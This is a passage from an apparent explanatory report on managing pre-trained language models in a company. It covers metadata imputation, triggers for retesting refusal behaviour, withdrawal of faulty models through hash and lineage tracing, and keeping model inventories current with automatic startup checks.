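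Software can infer some missing model metadata. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of modification were blank. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags. Including the predictions raised the number of traceable chains of modification from 31,795 to 131,788 and showed that fine-tuning was heavily under-reported. A company could use such predictions to decide what to ask a publisher, but it should not record them in its inventory as facts. This matters most for licences, because a predicted licence does not give anyone permission to use a model.

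### When to test again

| Event | Why the earlier result may not hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New revision of the model or adapter | Retraining can change refusals by several points, even on the same data | Repeat the full test |
| Changed parent | The combined weights change even if the adapter does not | Repeat the full test and compare with the new parent |
| Adapter merged into its parent | The file is new, though the sums are nearly the same | Run a short comparison; repeat the full test if the merge includes other adapters |
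| New quantisation | Rounding changes the weights, and the copy may come from another publisher | Check the source and repeat the test on the rounded file |
| Changed chat template | The model receives different text for the same request | Inspect the change and repeat the full test |
| New use | Different users, languages or tools bring different requests | Add prompts for the new use and set new limits |

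Switching off reasoning, rewriting the system prompt or removing a filter should also trigger a test, even though none of these alters a model file. Scheduled retests are useful even when nothing appears to have changed, because people find new ways around refusals and a retest may reveal a change that nobody recorded.

### When someone withdraws a model

An inventory is most obviously useful when a publisher or hub withdraws a model, or when someone finds a serious fault in it. With a complete inventory, the company can search for the model's hash, list the systems that run the model and return each one to an approved version. The company should keep its own copy of the approved files and the model card, because the originals may disappear from the hub.

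The search must also cover the parent field, because a merged or quantized copy has a new hash and a search for the faulty file's hash alone would miss it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) follows flagged models through code, software packages, fine-tuned descendants and finished applications. It finds the descendants through the parent tags on Hugging Face, so it misses any whose publisher left the tag blank.

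Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their lineage test to find models derived from a faulty parent. A company would prompt the parent and the control models once, then reuse their outputs to check every model it runs. If ten of its models came from the faulty parent, the test would probably miss one or two, so it can supplement good records but not replace them.

### Do inventories become paperwork?

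Staff may fill in the record once to get approval and never look at it again. The bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated support this concern. Every one had all the required fields and would have passed an audit that checked only for those. Nearly every one also had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any meaningful content.

That study covers public models, not companies' own inventories. None of the research here measures how often a company's inventory matches what its servers are running, or how quickly such records go out of date. Keeping them current is likely to be difficult, especially for cloud services. CISA warns that these services' software changes so often that a new bill of materials for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer.

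The best remedy is to have the servers check the inventory automatically. When a model starts, the server can calculate the hashes of its files, including the template, and refuse to run it if they aren't on the approved list. An out-of-date record then stops a deployment, so someone has to correct it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes an existing tool that similarly checks a model's signature before the model starts, but only for workloads that an administrator has labelled. Engineers will also look for ways round a strict check if each approval takes weeks, which is a good reason to keep the short tests quick.

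A company can't run this check on a product that its supplier hosts, because it never sees the files. It can ask for a bill of materials and a contract term requiring notice before the supplier changes the model, its parent or its template. It can also send the product the same set of test prompts every week and, if the answers suddenly change, ask the supplier what it changed.
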